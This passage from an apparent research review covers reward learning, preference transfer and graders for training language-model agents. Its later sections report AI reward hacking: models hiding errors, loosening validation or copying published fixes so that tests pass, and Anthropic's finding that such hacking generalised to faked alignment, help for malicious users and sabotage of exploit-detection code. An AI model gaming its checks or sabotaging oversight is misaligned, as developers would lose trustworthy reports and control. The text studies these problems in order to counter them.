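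This seems to be what happened in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the standard estimate did worse than domain randomisation. When a program solved each level exactly and supplied the true regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. Exact solvers are easy to write for small grids but unavailable for most practical tasks.

Even perfect estimates of regret can lead to poor training if some regret is impossible to remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. The agent can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1. The set also contains ordinary mazes where the goal is worth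 0.9 and regret can't exceed 0.9. A generator that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep choosing the T-shaped ones, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the T-shaped mazes, then looking for the highest regret among the remaining levels. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, this worked significantly better than the usual method. It could also matter for proxy goals, because the usual method would neglect a level that separates two goals if other levels always had more regret.

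### When the reward comes from a model

All these experiments used the true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that, in practice, the reward may be wrong in exactly the rare levels that separate two goals. Their maze illustrates what could then go wrong, though the argument here follows from the definition of regret, not from an experiment.

Suppose a reward model has learned to give 1 for reaching the corner and nothing for the cheese. A policy that walks to the corner then has zero regret in every level when the generator calculates regret from that model. The generator therefore doesn't favor levels with the cheese elsewhere. A better search or an exact solver wouldn't help, because either would still look for the best return under the wrong reward.

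Even if the policy happened to learn to go to the cheese, regret-based training could undo this. The generator would find high regret in levels where the cheese was away from the corner and choose more of them, and training would teach the policy to go to the corner instead. A designer who saw regret fall to zero might conclude that the agent was safe in all the levels, when it had only become very good at pursuing the proxy.

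If the generator kept both rewards as candidates, as the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues does when it chooses environments for demonstrations, it would pick levels with the cheese away from the corner, because the best policy for one reward would usually lose return under the other. A person could then say which outcome is better. Several reward models fitted to the same comparisons could supply the two candidates, but only if they don't all learn the same cue.

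## Carrying learned preferences to new tasks

A reward model that has learned the right goal for one task can still be wrong on a new task, because the new task has a different goal. Suppose people's comparisons have taught a kitchen robot to bring coffee, and its learned reward gives points for a full cup on the table, for short paths and for keeping away from people. If the robot moves to a kitchen with a more slippery floor, the designer wants to keep all three terms and only has to worry about whether the reward still works under the new dynamics. If the robot's next job is washing up, the designer wants to keep the points for short paths and for avoiding people, but not those for a full cup.

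The reward for task k can be written as

R_k(τ) = S(τ) + G_k(τ)

where S is what people want in every task and G_k is what they want only in task k. A learner could add any function to S and subtract it from every G_k without changing a single predicted answer. Comparisons alone therefore never determine the split, however many tasks they cover. Amin, Jiang and Singh avoided this problem in repeated IRL by assuming that the learner already knows G_k. Most reward models have to rely on something else, such as a written description of the task.

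Tasks could have several things in common:

- features, such as the distance between a gripper and an object, which each task may weight differently
- judgements of progress, such as whether the robot is getting closer to what the instruction asks for
- constraints, such as avoiding collisions, which apply with the same force everywhere
- a general ability to judge, such as checking a claim against a reliable source

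### Attaching reasons to preferences

People can often say why they prefer one clip, and the same reason may apply to several tasks. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons in a method called ReCouPLe. A language model with fixed parameters turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is

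r(τ, task) = φ(τ) · θ

ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it. Say ψ = (1, 0) stands for the reason "lifts the puck cleanly", θ = (0.6, 0.8), and φ is larger by (2, 1) for the preferred clip. The part along ψ contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the difference in reward, and the rest contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. An ordinary reward model would use the whole difference of 2.0 to explain the person's choice. ReCouPLe uses only the 1.2, so the network has to represent clean lifting along ψ. The strict version also pushes the remaining 0.8 towards zero, while a looser version only pushes it to be smaller than the part along ψ.

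On a new task, θ changes but the direction for clean lifting stays the same. Hwang and colleagues tested this in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained on pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and carrying it over a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. The new task was to carry the puck with no wall in the way. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two clips correctly.

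| Method | Average on the three training tasks | Carrying over a wall (training) | Carrying without a wall (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 78% | 58% | 55% |
| Reasons as a separate training signal | 81% | 65% | 55% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 79% | 65% | 66% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 79% | 66% | 63% |

The methods scored about the same on average on the training tasks, though they differed by up to eight points on individual ones. ReCouPLe clearly outperformed the others on the new task. A designer who compared the methods only on the training tasks would have had little reason to choose it.

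The second row is the most informative comparison. That method had the same reasons as ReCouPLe and was as accurate on the most similar training task, but it lost nine points when the wall disappeared. The difference evidently came from how training used the reasons.

The gain is still modest. Guessing would score 50%, and the test had only 100 pairs per task, so a score of 66% has a standard error of about five points. The new task was also favourable because every part of it had occurred in training. Hwang and colleagues describe it as roughly the task of carrying over a wall minus the difference between the two pushing tasks. Both the preferences and the reasons came from a program that knew the components of the true reward, whereas a person might give a vague reason or leave out the one that mattered.

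People may not have to give a reason for every choice. In a separate test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes after the researchers swapped the colours that had distinguished them in training. Strict ReCouPLe ranked 82% of pairs correctly when all the comparisons had reasons and 78% when only a quarter did. A model trained on that task without any reasons reached 54%.

### Borrowing answers from old tasks

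Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, transfer preferences without collecting any new human comparisons on the target task. Their method has five steps:

1. People compare pairs of runs on one or more source tasks, giving 100 answers per task.
2. A trajectory encoder turns each run into a vector. Each task has its own input layer, because robots can have different numbers of joints, and all tasks share the later layers.
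3. A second network compresses the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Training gives the compressed differences a similar average and spread in every source task, while keeping enough information to predict the human answers.
4. A reward model learns from the trajectory vectors and the same answers.
5. On the target task, the encoder and reward model start from their learned parameters. A policy generates new pairs of runs, and an algorithm labels them by matching them to source pairs.

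The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty is low if pairs of runs that are close together on the target task match pairs that are close together on the source tasks. Each new pair can match several old ones and gets its label from theirs, weighted by how strongly they match. If 70% of the matching weight goes to old pairs where people preferred the first run, the new label is "first run" with a confidence of 0.7.

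The algorithm then reduces the weight of unfamiliar pairs. It measures the second network's error in reconstructing a pair from its compressed form, and multiplies the confidence by exp(−error / average error on the source tasks). If the confidence is 0.7, a pair with the average error gets a weight of 0.7 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.26, and one with twice the average error gets 0.7 × e⁻² ≈ 0.09. Early in training, most of the pairs come from familiar behaviour.

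Matching by distances may fail to identify which run in each pair is preferred. Swapping the two runs in every new pair would reverse all the correct labels. But if the swap only mirrored the compressed points, the distances between them would stay the same, and the algorithm would return the same labels. The method therefore needs some asymmetry in how the network represents the pairs. In the experiments, its labels were still more accurate than those from a vision-language model or from PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions.

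The tests included a simulated walker and simulated arms that opened doors, closed drawers and stacked cubes. Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or exceeded methods trained on the true reward or on comparisons derived from it. The likely explanation is that the other methods had to learn everything from scratch, since transferred labels can't be more accurate than the true reward. Without the pretrained reward model, the policy learned more slowly at first but later caught up on several tasks.

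Changing the robot as well as the task lowered performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. PrefO2O's policies succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking and 6 of 10 at picking and placing, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL's.

Wang and colleagues compared the compressed differences with three measurable properties of the motion to see what the method had transferred. Preferred runs tended to get closer to the object, take a more direct path and, to a lesser extent, move more smoothly. These preferences are reasonable for most work with a robot arm, but none is specific to the target task. The researchers say transfer remains an open problem when the new preferences concern behaviour that no source task involved.

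### One reward model for many robots

A third approach trains a single reward model on as many tasks as possible, giving it the instruction for each one. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which already connects images with words. It trains this model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The data includes many failed attempts.

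For a successful demonstration, the model learns to predict progress at each frame. Frame t of T has a progress label of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half finished. This label is only approximate, because a robot that waits for three frames appears to make progress while it stands still. Failed attempts are harder to label because progress can rise and then fall. The model therefore also learns to say which of two videos better carries out an instruction, using three kinds of comparison:

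- A successful attempt should beat a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the right task should beat a video of another task, which has zero progress throughout.
- A video played forwards should beat a version in which part of it runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

None of these comparisons requires a new human judgement. The wrong-task comparisons also help the model separate S from G_k, since it learns that skilful behaviour earns no reward if the instruction was for a different task. All videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

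Liang and colleagues report that the model's rewards ranked behaviour 14% better than those of earlier models, measured by rank correlation, across existing benchmarks and six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. The model was also a relative 32% better at telling successful runs from poor ones. In real-robot applications such as reinforcement learning and selecting demonstrations to copy, it led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. Comparisons helped even when all the original videos showed expert demonstrations, so the benefit doesn't come only from adding failures.

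These improvements concern whether a robot completes its task. If two runs both put a plate in the rack but one nearly hits a person, nothing in the training described above would lead the model to score the safer run higher. A designer would have to add comparisons about safety, but would probably not need to change the model.

### Predicting success from a few labelled runs

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) give their reward model, Precog-RM, a small amount of evidence from each new task. Precog-RM predicts whether a language-model agent will succeed, using the agent's actions and the environment's responses but not the agent's private reasoning.

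A text encoder with fixed parameters turns every action and observation into a vector. A small trainable network then turns the whole rollout into one vector of 128 numbers. To adapt to a new task, the designer supplies a few rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Precog-RM averages the vectors of the successes to get one point, averages those of the failures to get another, and predicts

P(success) = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₀))

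where d₁ is the new rollout's distance from the success point and d₀ its distance from the failure point. With d₁ = 1 and d₀ = 2, the predicted probability is 73%. Adapting to the new task requires no further training.

During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a task, forms the two points from four successes and four failures, and adjusts the network to classify eight other rollouts of the same task. The network learns what tends to separate success from failure across tasks, and the labelled rollouts show what success looks like in a particular task.

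Gill and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Four successes and five failures form 20 pairs, so a model that ranks 16 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.80. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The researchers calculate AUROC within each task and then average, so a model can't raise its result by giving higher scores to every attempt at an easy task. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still give badly wrong probabilities.

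The three benchmarks covered customer service, calling software functions, and diagnosing simulated patients. On customer service tasks it had not seen in training, the network reached an AUROC of 0.871 when given one success and one failure, and 0.926 when given eight of each. The best classifier trained from scratch on each task needed eight of each to reach 0.874.

Precog-RM needs at least one success and one failure to make a prediction. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, collecting four successes takes about 400 rollouts on average. Gill and colleagues left out tasks where the agent always succeeded or always failed, so their results provide little evidence about such cases.

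They also used Precog-RM's predictions as rewards while training a smaller language model on customer service tasks. Precog-RM stopped a rollout once its confidence in a predicted outcome was high enough, and supplied that outcome as the reward. In one setting, this reduced computation by 47%, and the trained model solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. A setting that stopped rollouts more readily reduced computation by 63%, but the trained model solved only 28.3% of the tasks.

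### More policies or more benchmarks

Gill and colleagues also varied the training data, by adding rollouts from other policies and by adding other benchmarks. The three policies were the language models DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. In the following table, all training data comes from the same benchmark as the test tasks, but the test tasks are new. Scores are averaged over the three benchmarks.

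| Policy in the test | Trained on one other policy (average) | Trained on both other policies | Trained on the tested policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

Training on a second policy as well raised the average from 0.795 to 0.835, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap to a model trained on the tested policy. Different agents make different mistakes, so a network trained on two agents' failures is less likely to wrongly associate one agent's habits with failure.

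More data and more tasks could explain part of the gain that Gill and colleagues attribute to the variety of policies alone. They reason that every policy attempted the same tasks, but the training used only tasks on which a policy had at least eight successes and eight failures, and these differed between policies. In the function-calling benchmark, 93 tasks met this condition for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 36 for GPT-5-mini, so adding DeepSeek-V3.2's rollouts to GPT-5-mini's added at least 57 tasks. A second policy also brought more rollouts. Longer training can't explain the gain, because the number of training episodes stayed at 10,000.

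Adding benchmarks had a very different effect. The next table uses training data from all three policies.

| Training data | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark as the test | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| One other benchmark | 0.763 to 0.796 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.617 to 0.619 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
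| None (random parameters) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The last row is for an untrained network, which can still use the labelled rollouts and the text encoder. On an unseen benchmark, the trained network did worse than the untrained one in every case, by 0.013 to 0.066. Gill and colleagues suggest that training overwrites useful structure in the text vectors. An untrained network roughly preserves which rollouts resemble each other, while a trained one may discard differences that didn't matter in customer service but do matter in medicine.

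The trained network reached an AUROC of 0.763 on an unseen benchmark, which is well above chance, but the untrained network did better with the same labelled rollouts and text encoder. Without that comparison, the result might have looked like a partial success.

Two other benchmarks are too few to show whether 50 would help. Benchmarks also differ in many ways, including their tools, style of text and definition of success, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the harm. It also doesn't show that a variety of tasks is useless, because all the networks trained on many tasks within each benchmark and the researchers didn't vary the number of tasks separately.

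Medical diagnosis was difficult for another reason. When the researchers kept a rollout's history and regenerated only the final diagnosis, the answer sometimes changed from right to wrong. They estimate that for the three policies in the main tests, even a perfect reader of the history could reach only about 0.89 to 0.95. This limit depends on the agent, so changing the training tasks would not remove it.

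### Judging long answers

General judges of text can do better outside their training data. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to compare long factual answers. The judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides.

The training data consists of 27,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model answers a question once with a source document and once without it, and the answer with the document counts as better. On new questions built in the same way, OpenReward chose correctly 91.3% of the time, while RRM-7B, another judge of the same size, scored 54.3%. This test favours OpenReward because its searches may find the source document and it was trained on pairs that differ in the same way. A third judge, trained on the same pairs without search, scored 68.0%, so the format of the pairs probably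 accounts for only part of OpenReward's lead.

On two existing benchmarks with different kinds of question, the lead over RRM-7B almost disappeared:

| Judge | Training pairs | PandaLM | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| RRM-7B | 420,000 | 77.7% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 100,000 | 72.4% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 70.5% |

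OpenReward's lead of 37 points on the training domains shrank to 0.4 points elsewhere, although it used much less training data. Hu and colleagues also found that the training sets of JudgeLRM-7B and RM-R1 overlap substantially with RewardBench, while OpenReward's hardly does. This overlap would normally favour those two judges, so OpenReward's lead over them may understate the true difference.

OpenReward had no labelled examples from the new benchmarks, whereas Precog-RM had eight per task and still did worse than an untrained network. The difference is probably due to their starting points. OpenReward began as a general language model that could already read and compare answers, and a KL penalty kept it close to that model during training. Precog-RM's network began with random parameters and learned about outcomes only from its training benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the tasks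 differ. The table also contains only trained judges, so it doesn't show whether training improved or damaged the judgement of OpenReward's original model on these two benchmarks.

### Choosing which tasks to add

Adding tasks usually adds data too, which makes the value of variety hard to measure. Wang and colleagues found that several source tasks generally worked better than one, but three source tasks also supplied 300 human answers instead of 100. Results with a single source task depended heavily on the task, and some single tasks worked nearly as well as several.

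The cube experiments allow a fairer comparison. Hwang and colleagues made the larger cube red in two tasks and blue in the other two, then swapped the colours in the test. The next table shows results for the same total of 4,000 training comparisons, with numerical descriptions of the scene. The scores are averages over picking up and placing the cube.

| Method | 2,000 comparisons on each of two tasks | 1,000 comparisons on each of four tasks |
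|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 73% | 77% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 92% | 83% |

Spreading the comparisons over more tasks helped slightly when they came without reasons, but when they included reasons, it was better to collect more comparisons on the two tasks in the test. A plausible explanation is that the model had already learned to ignore colour from the reason "the cube is larger", so it had less to learn from the other tasks. These are averages over three training runs, so the four-point difference may be noise.

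A model can still rely on colour when different tasks use opposite colours, because it also receives the task description and can learn to prefer red when picking up and blue when pushing. This may have happened in a version with camera images. After the colours were swapped, a model trained only on picking up ranked 17% of pairs correctly, as did one trained on both picking up and pushing. A model trained on all four tasks ranked 53% correctly, but it also had twice as many comparisons as the two-task model. To rule out reliance on colour directly, a designer can vary the colours within each task.

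For a language-model agent, the results from Gill and colleagues support collecting rollouts from several policies in the domain where the agent will work. If it will work in several domains, the designer can train one network on all of them. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.015 compared with separate networks, while leaving out the target domain lowered it by at least 0.1.

Transfer can also go wrong when the new task looks familiar but people want something different. Suppose that in every source task people preferred the robot arm that reached the object sooner, and the new task is to pick up a full glass of water. PrefO2O would match a fast and a slow approach to similar pairs from the source tasks, where people always chose the fast one. Both parts of the confidence weight would be high, because the source answers agree and the motion is familiar. The robot would learn to rush and might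 spill the water. A few human comparisons on the new task would expose the mistake, but PrefO2O doesn't collect any.

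## Environments and graders for language-model agents

An environment for training a language-model agent usually comes with its own source of reward. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, call the whole package a gym and list its parts as a task, an executable environment and a verifier. In a coding gym, the task might be an instruction to fix a bug, the executable environment a copy of the code repository with a command line, and the verifier a set of unit tests. "Grader" is a broader word for the last part, which can take three forms:

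- A checker can run tests or compare a database with the state it should be in.
- A rubric lists criteria in words, and a language model decides whether the outcome or the rollout meets them.
- A trained reward model, such as Precog-RM, learns from earlier judgements.

Checkers and rubrics require their writers to define success in advance, while a reward model only requires people to recognise it. Recent work on building environments for agents still relies almost entirely on checkers and rubrics.

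### How the grader selects the tasks

A designer who needs thousands of graded tasks tends to choose tasks that are easy to grade. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent reasoning problems and write programs to check the answers. They first removed topics that don't suit rule-based checks, which left mostly logic and algorithms, such as sorting, path finding and Boolean satisfiability.

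Noronha and colleagues build each task around an answer they can compute. They write a blueprint that fixes the solution and the success criteria before they create the environment. In their example, a purchasing manager doubts a report about his Asia-Pacific suppliers and asks whether they are meeting the standard. The answer comes from two database tables, which show that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time and that the standard is 90%. The database also contains a misleading threshold of 85% for a different measure. Every task built this way has a checkable answer, but if the manager wanted to know whether to drop a supplier, someone would first have to write down what makes such a decision good.

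*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives the mix of tasks used to train a family of language models:

| Kind of task | Share of the mix | Main grader |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | Unit tests, with a language model judging quality |
| Visual design | 13% | Rubrics and comparisons of the finished designs |
| General tool use | 12% | Rubric items, checked by code or by a language model |
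| Cybersecurity | 4% | Fixed rules |

The remaining 3% tested how well the models follow a long context. Where a reliable reward was hard to design, as in scientific research or long game-development projects, Xiaomi trained teacher models on synthetic demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning on the task. The main model then learned from the teachers.

Within a single task, models also learn to meet easy criteria at the expense of harder ones. When Xiaomi trained a model on unit tests without a quality grader, audits found that it increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened validation or changed more than instructed. A maintainer would object to all of these habits, but they can help code pass its tests.

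### Building the coding tasks for MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi built and tested its coding tasks in six steps:

1. Collect or generate tasks. The sources include code changes proposed on GitHub, everyday requests from Xiaomi's employees and functions in existing programs. If a proposed change lacks a good description of the problem, a language model writes one without giving away the solution.
2. Run the tests with and without a reference solution. Tests of the new behaviour must fail without it and pass with it, and tests of existing behaviour must pass both times. The results must be the same in eight reruns.
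3. Have a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts, works out what a correct solution requires and compares its own verdicts with the test results. If it rejects a solution that passed, the tests may be too lax. If it accepts one that failed, they may be too strict.
4. Remove anything that could reveal the solution, such as old build logs and later versions of the code, and block network access to published fixes.
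5. Have a "hack agent" look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. Close the gaps it finds, and repeat until it finds none in any environment.
6. Continue to audit rollouts during training, and use any new exploits to improve the environments.

The early checks can easily miss rare problems. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row. If an agent uses a particular exploit in 5% of its attempts, the chance of seeing it in four attempts is about 19%. The hack agent searches for exploits deliberately, and it found many that had not appeared during training and that the existing clean-up did not prevent.

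Xiaomi reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final run. That figure excludes any exploits Xiaomi's audits missed. At about 25,000 rollouts per training step, even 1% would be 250 rollouts per step.

For general tool use, Xiaomi looked for ambiguous rubric items by comparing verdicts from several judge models and repeated verdicts from the same model. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so a review agent also examined rollouts from stronger and weaker models. Xiaomi then tested the graders on solutions that looked correct but did not complete the task.

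In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent had to reproduce a particular software fault. Language-model judges gave different verdicts on the same answer, so Xiaomi used a rule that compares the fault's type and location with those in a known report. For visual design, a grader compared all the results for the same request and rewarded the clearly better ones. This resembles learning from preference comparisons, except that a model makes the comparisons.

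### Generated checkers

In ReSyn, a language model writes a small Python program for each environment. One function generates problems at a chosen difficulty, another turns them into questions, and a third checks the answers. In one environment, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from the top left to the bottom right with the lowest total. The checker calculates the lowest possible total and compares it with the answer. Once written, the program can produce any number of problems.

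He and colleagues generated eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, and 418 passed their filters. In one filter, a language model judged the code and the questions. Another required the success rate to fall as the difficulty setting rose, which removed environments where the model always succeeded or always failed. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 16,000 problems, using three sources of reward. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of reasoning tasks, Big-Bench Hard and Big-Bench Extra Hard.

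| Source of reward | Big-Bench Hard | Big-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Generated checker | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Match with an answer computed by generated code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Match with an answer the language model reasoned out | 68.8% | 14.3% |

He et al. conclude that checking answers gives better supervision than generating them, because the language model can write a checker for a problem it can't solve. But the first two methods differ by only 0.3 points on Big-Bench Hard, so most of the advantage seems to come from running code. In the grid example, the checker solves the problem itself. On the harder benchmark, the source of reward made almost no difference.

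He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the number of problems at about 16,000. Accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was 71.2% with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400. The largest set was clearly the best, but training on just 25 environments gave more than half of the total gain. They report only one model for each number of environments, so the order of the two smaller sets may depend on which environments they happened to draw. They also got some of the keywords by showing a language model problems from Big-Bench Hard, which may have made the training tasks unusually relevant to that benchmark.

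### Simulated tools and rubrics

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, built environments for tasks that are harder to reduce to a single answer. Their framework, SynthAgent, works as follows:

1. A large language model imagines a person with a job to do, such as an engineer repairing a database. It writes down the steps, invents the tools and lists forbidden actions, such as rebooting the system.
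2. It rewrites the task as a vague request and moves the missing details into a private note for a simulated user. The agent has to ask for them.
3. A smaller language model plays both the user and the tools. It keeps a list of earlier tool calls and replies so that the same call gets the same reply in every rollout.
4. Another language model turns the planned steps into a rubric, using several attempts by a strong model to see how the task actually unfolds.

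The reward is the average of the fraction of subgoals the agent completed and the fraction of required exchanges it had with the user. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and has one of two required exchanges scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. An agent that takes a forbidden action scores zero.

Lyu and colleagues generated 15,096 of these tasks and added about 4,000 reasoning problems. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 42.9% on seven sets of tool-use tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which had been trained on tool use by its developer but not on this data, averaged 36.0%. The tests checked whether the agent had changed the environment's state correctly, so the trained model can't have improved only by learning to get high scores from a rubric judge.

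Withholding details from the training requests was essential. On the retail tasks of one benchmark, the model scored 57.2% when trained this way, 35.3% when the requests included all the details, and 38.2% when it was trained on the reasoning problems alone. When an instruction already sets out the steps, nearly every rollout follows them, so the reward differs little between rollouts.

A generated checker can grade a problem that its author can't solve, if the author can write the rules. SynthAgent, by contrast, discards tasks where the strong model completes too little of the plan. Its rubric can include a preference about how to do a job, such as not rebooting the system, but a language model also generated that preference. The simulated tools could also cause errors, because an agent could learn to rely on replies that a real tool would never give.

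### How far agents improve in other environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained each language model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA has the agent answer questions using a search engine, and TextCraft is a text version of crafting in Minecraft. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent gives written commands, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table shows how many points a 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost from training.

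| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer between easier and harder tasks in the same environment was much better. Training only on the easier half of the WebShop tasks raised the success rate on the harder half from 17.4% to 77.5%.

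Training in BabyAI had the worst result, reducing the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent comes to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model with the same training improved on WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%.

Training in several environments one after another worked better. An agent that had learned WebShop and then trained in TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained there from the start, and kept its WebShop score of about 86%. After training in all five environments in turn, agents did about as well as agents trained on a mixture.

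Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found worse transfer between WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on demonstrations and with a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop, then trained it further in one environment at a time. Success fell in all 12 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment. After training in WebShop, the success rate in ALFWorld fell from 21.9% to 17.0%. After training in ALFWorld, the rate in WebShop fell from 38.3% to either 30.5% or 17.8%, because the paper gives two figures for this result.

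The two studies used different models and environments, so several things could explain the disagreement. One possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained on three of the four environments and could forget what it had learned, while Xi and colleagues' model started without such training.

Liu and colleagues found that models kept more of their other abilities after training in Sokoban or SciWorld than in WebShop or ALFWorld. They attribute this to Sokoban and SciWorld having long state descriptions (around 3,000 characters) and tasks that take many steps. ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long, and WebShop's tasks take fewer steps. Realism seemed to matter little, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative because they compared only four environments.

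They then tested the first property by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the state descriptions in half of the rollouts. With the same starting model, this raised total success in the unseen environments by 6% to 33%, depending on where the model trained. Eight of the nine scores were still lower than before training. The experiment tested only distractions, so it doesn't show that more useful information would help.

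The demonstrations protected performance in the environments they covered but made it more vulnerable in others. Training in Sokoban reduced WebShop success by 56% in a model without the demonstrations and by 11% in a model with them. The demonstrations did not include Sokoban, and training in WebShop raised Sokoban success by 2% in the model without them but reduced it by 36% in the model with them.

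Agents may also have to do familiar tasks through an unfamiliar harness, the program that connects a model to its environment and gives it instructions and tools. Xiaomi trained a model on coding tasks with four simple harnesses, and its average success rate with three other harnesses rose from about 50% before the training to 66% after it. This result doesn't show how much the model would have improved if it had trained with only one harness.

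These results all concern policies. In both cross-environment studies, the environments' own rules supplied the reward, so no reward model had to transfer. A policy may improve in a new environment because it has learned to search better or to follow a command format, so its improvement is little evidence of whether a learned reward would still match the right preferences there.

### What a flawed grader teaches

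Agents often train on several attempts at the same task. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and makes attempts with a positive difference more likely. Suppose two of four attempts solve the task, one passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and one fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The exploit and the two real solutions each have a difference of 0.25, so the algorithm reinforces them equally.

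The effect is stronger on hard tasks. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and the only pass is an exploit, the exploit's reward is about 0.94 above the average. Conversely, if a grader rejects valid solutions, training makes those solutions less likely.

In early experiments, Xiaomi's agents sometimes found a published fix for a bug and copied it. The copied fix passed the tests but didn't show that the agent could work out a repair itself. Such an agent has learned a shortcut that may not exist in its next environment. It may also have learned something broader about how to treat instructions.

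MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this second possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model information about ways to exploit graders, then trained it in vulnerable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to exploit the graders, it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded, in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting exploits, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

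Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. This is similar to the coverage problem in preference training, because the safety data did not include the situations where the problem remained. Three measures worked better:

- preventing the model from exploiting the graders in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
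- telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting

The third measure, inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still exploited the graders in over 99% of cases. The rewarded actions hardly changed, so the model's wider behaviour evidently depended on whether the instruction made those actions a violation. For a language-model agent, the wording of the task is therefore a feature of the environment that affects what the agent learns from a reward.

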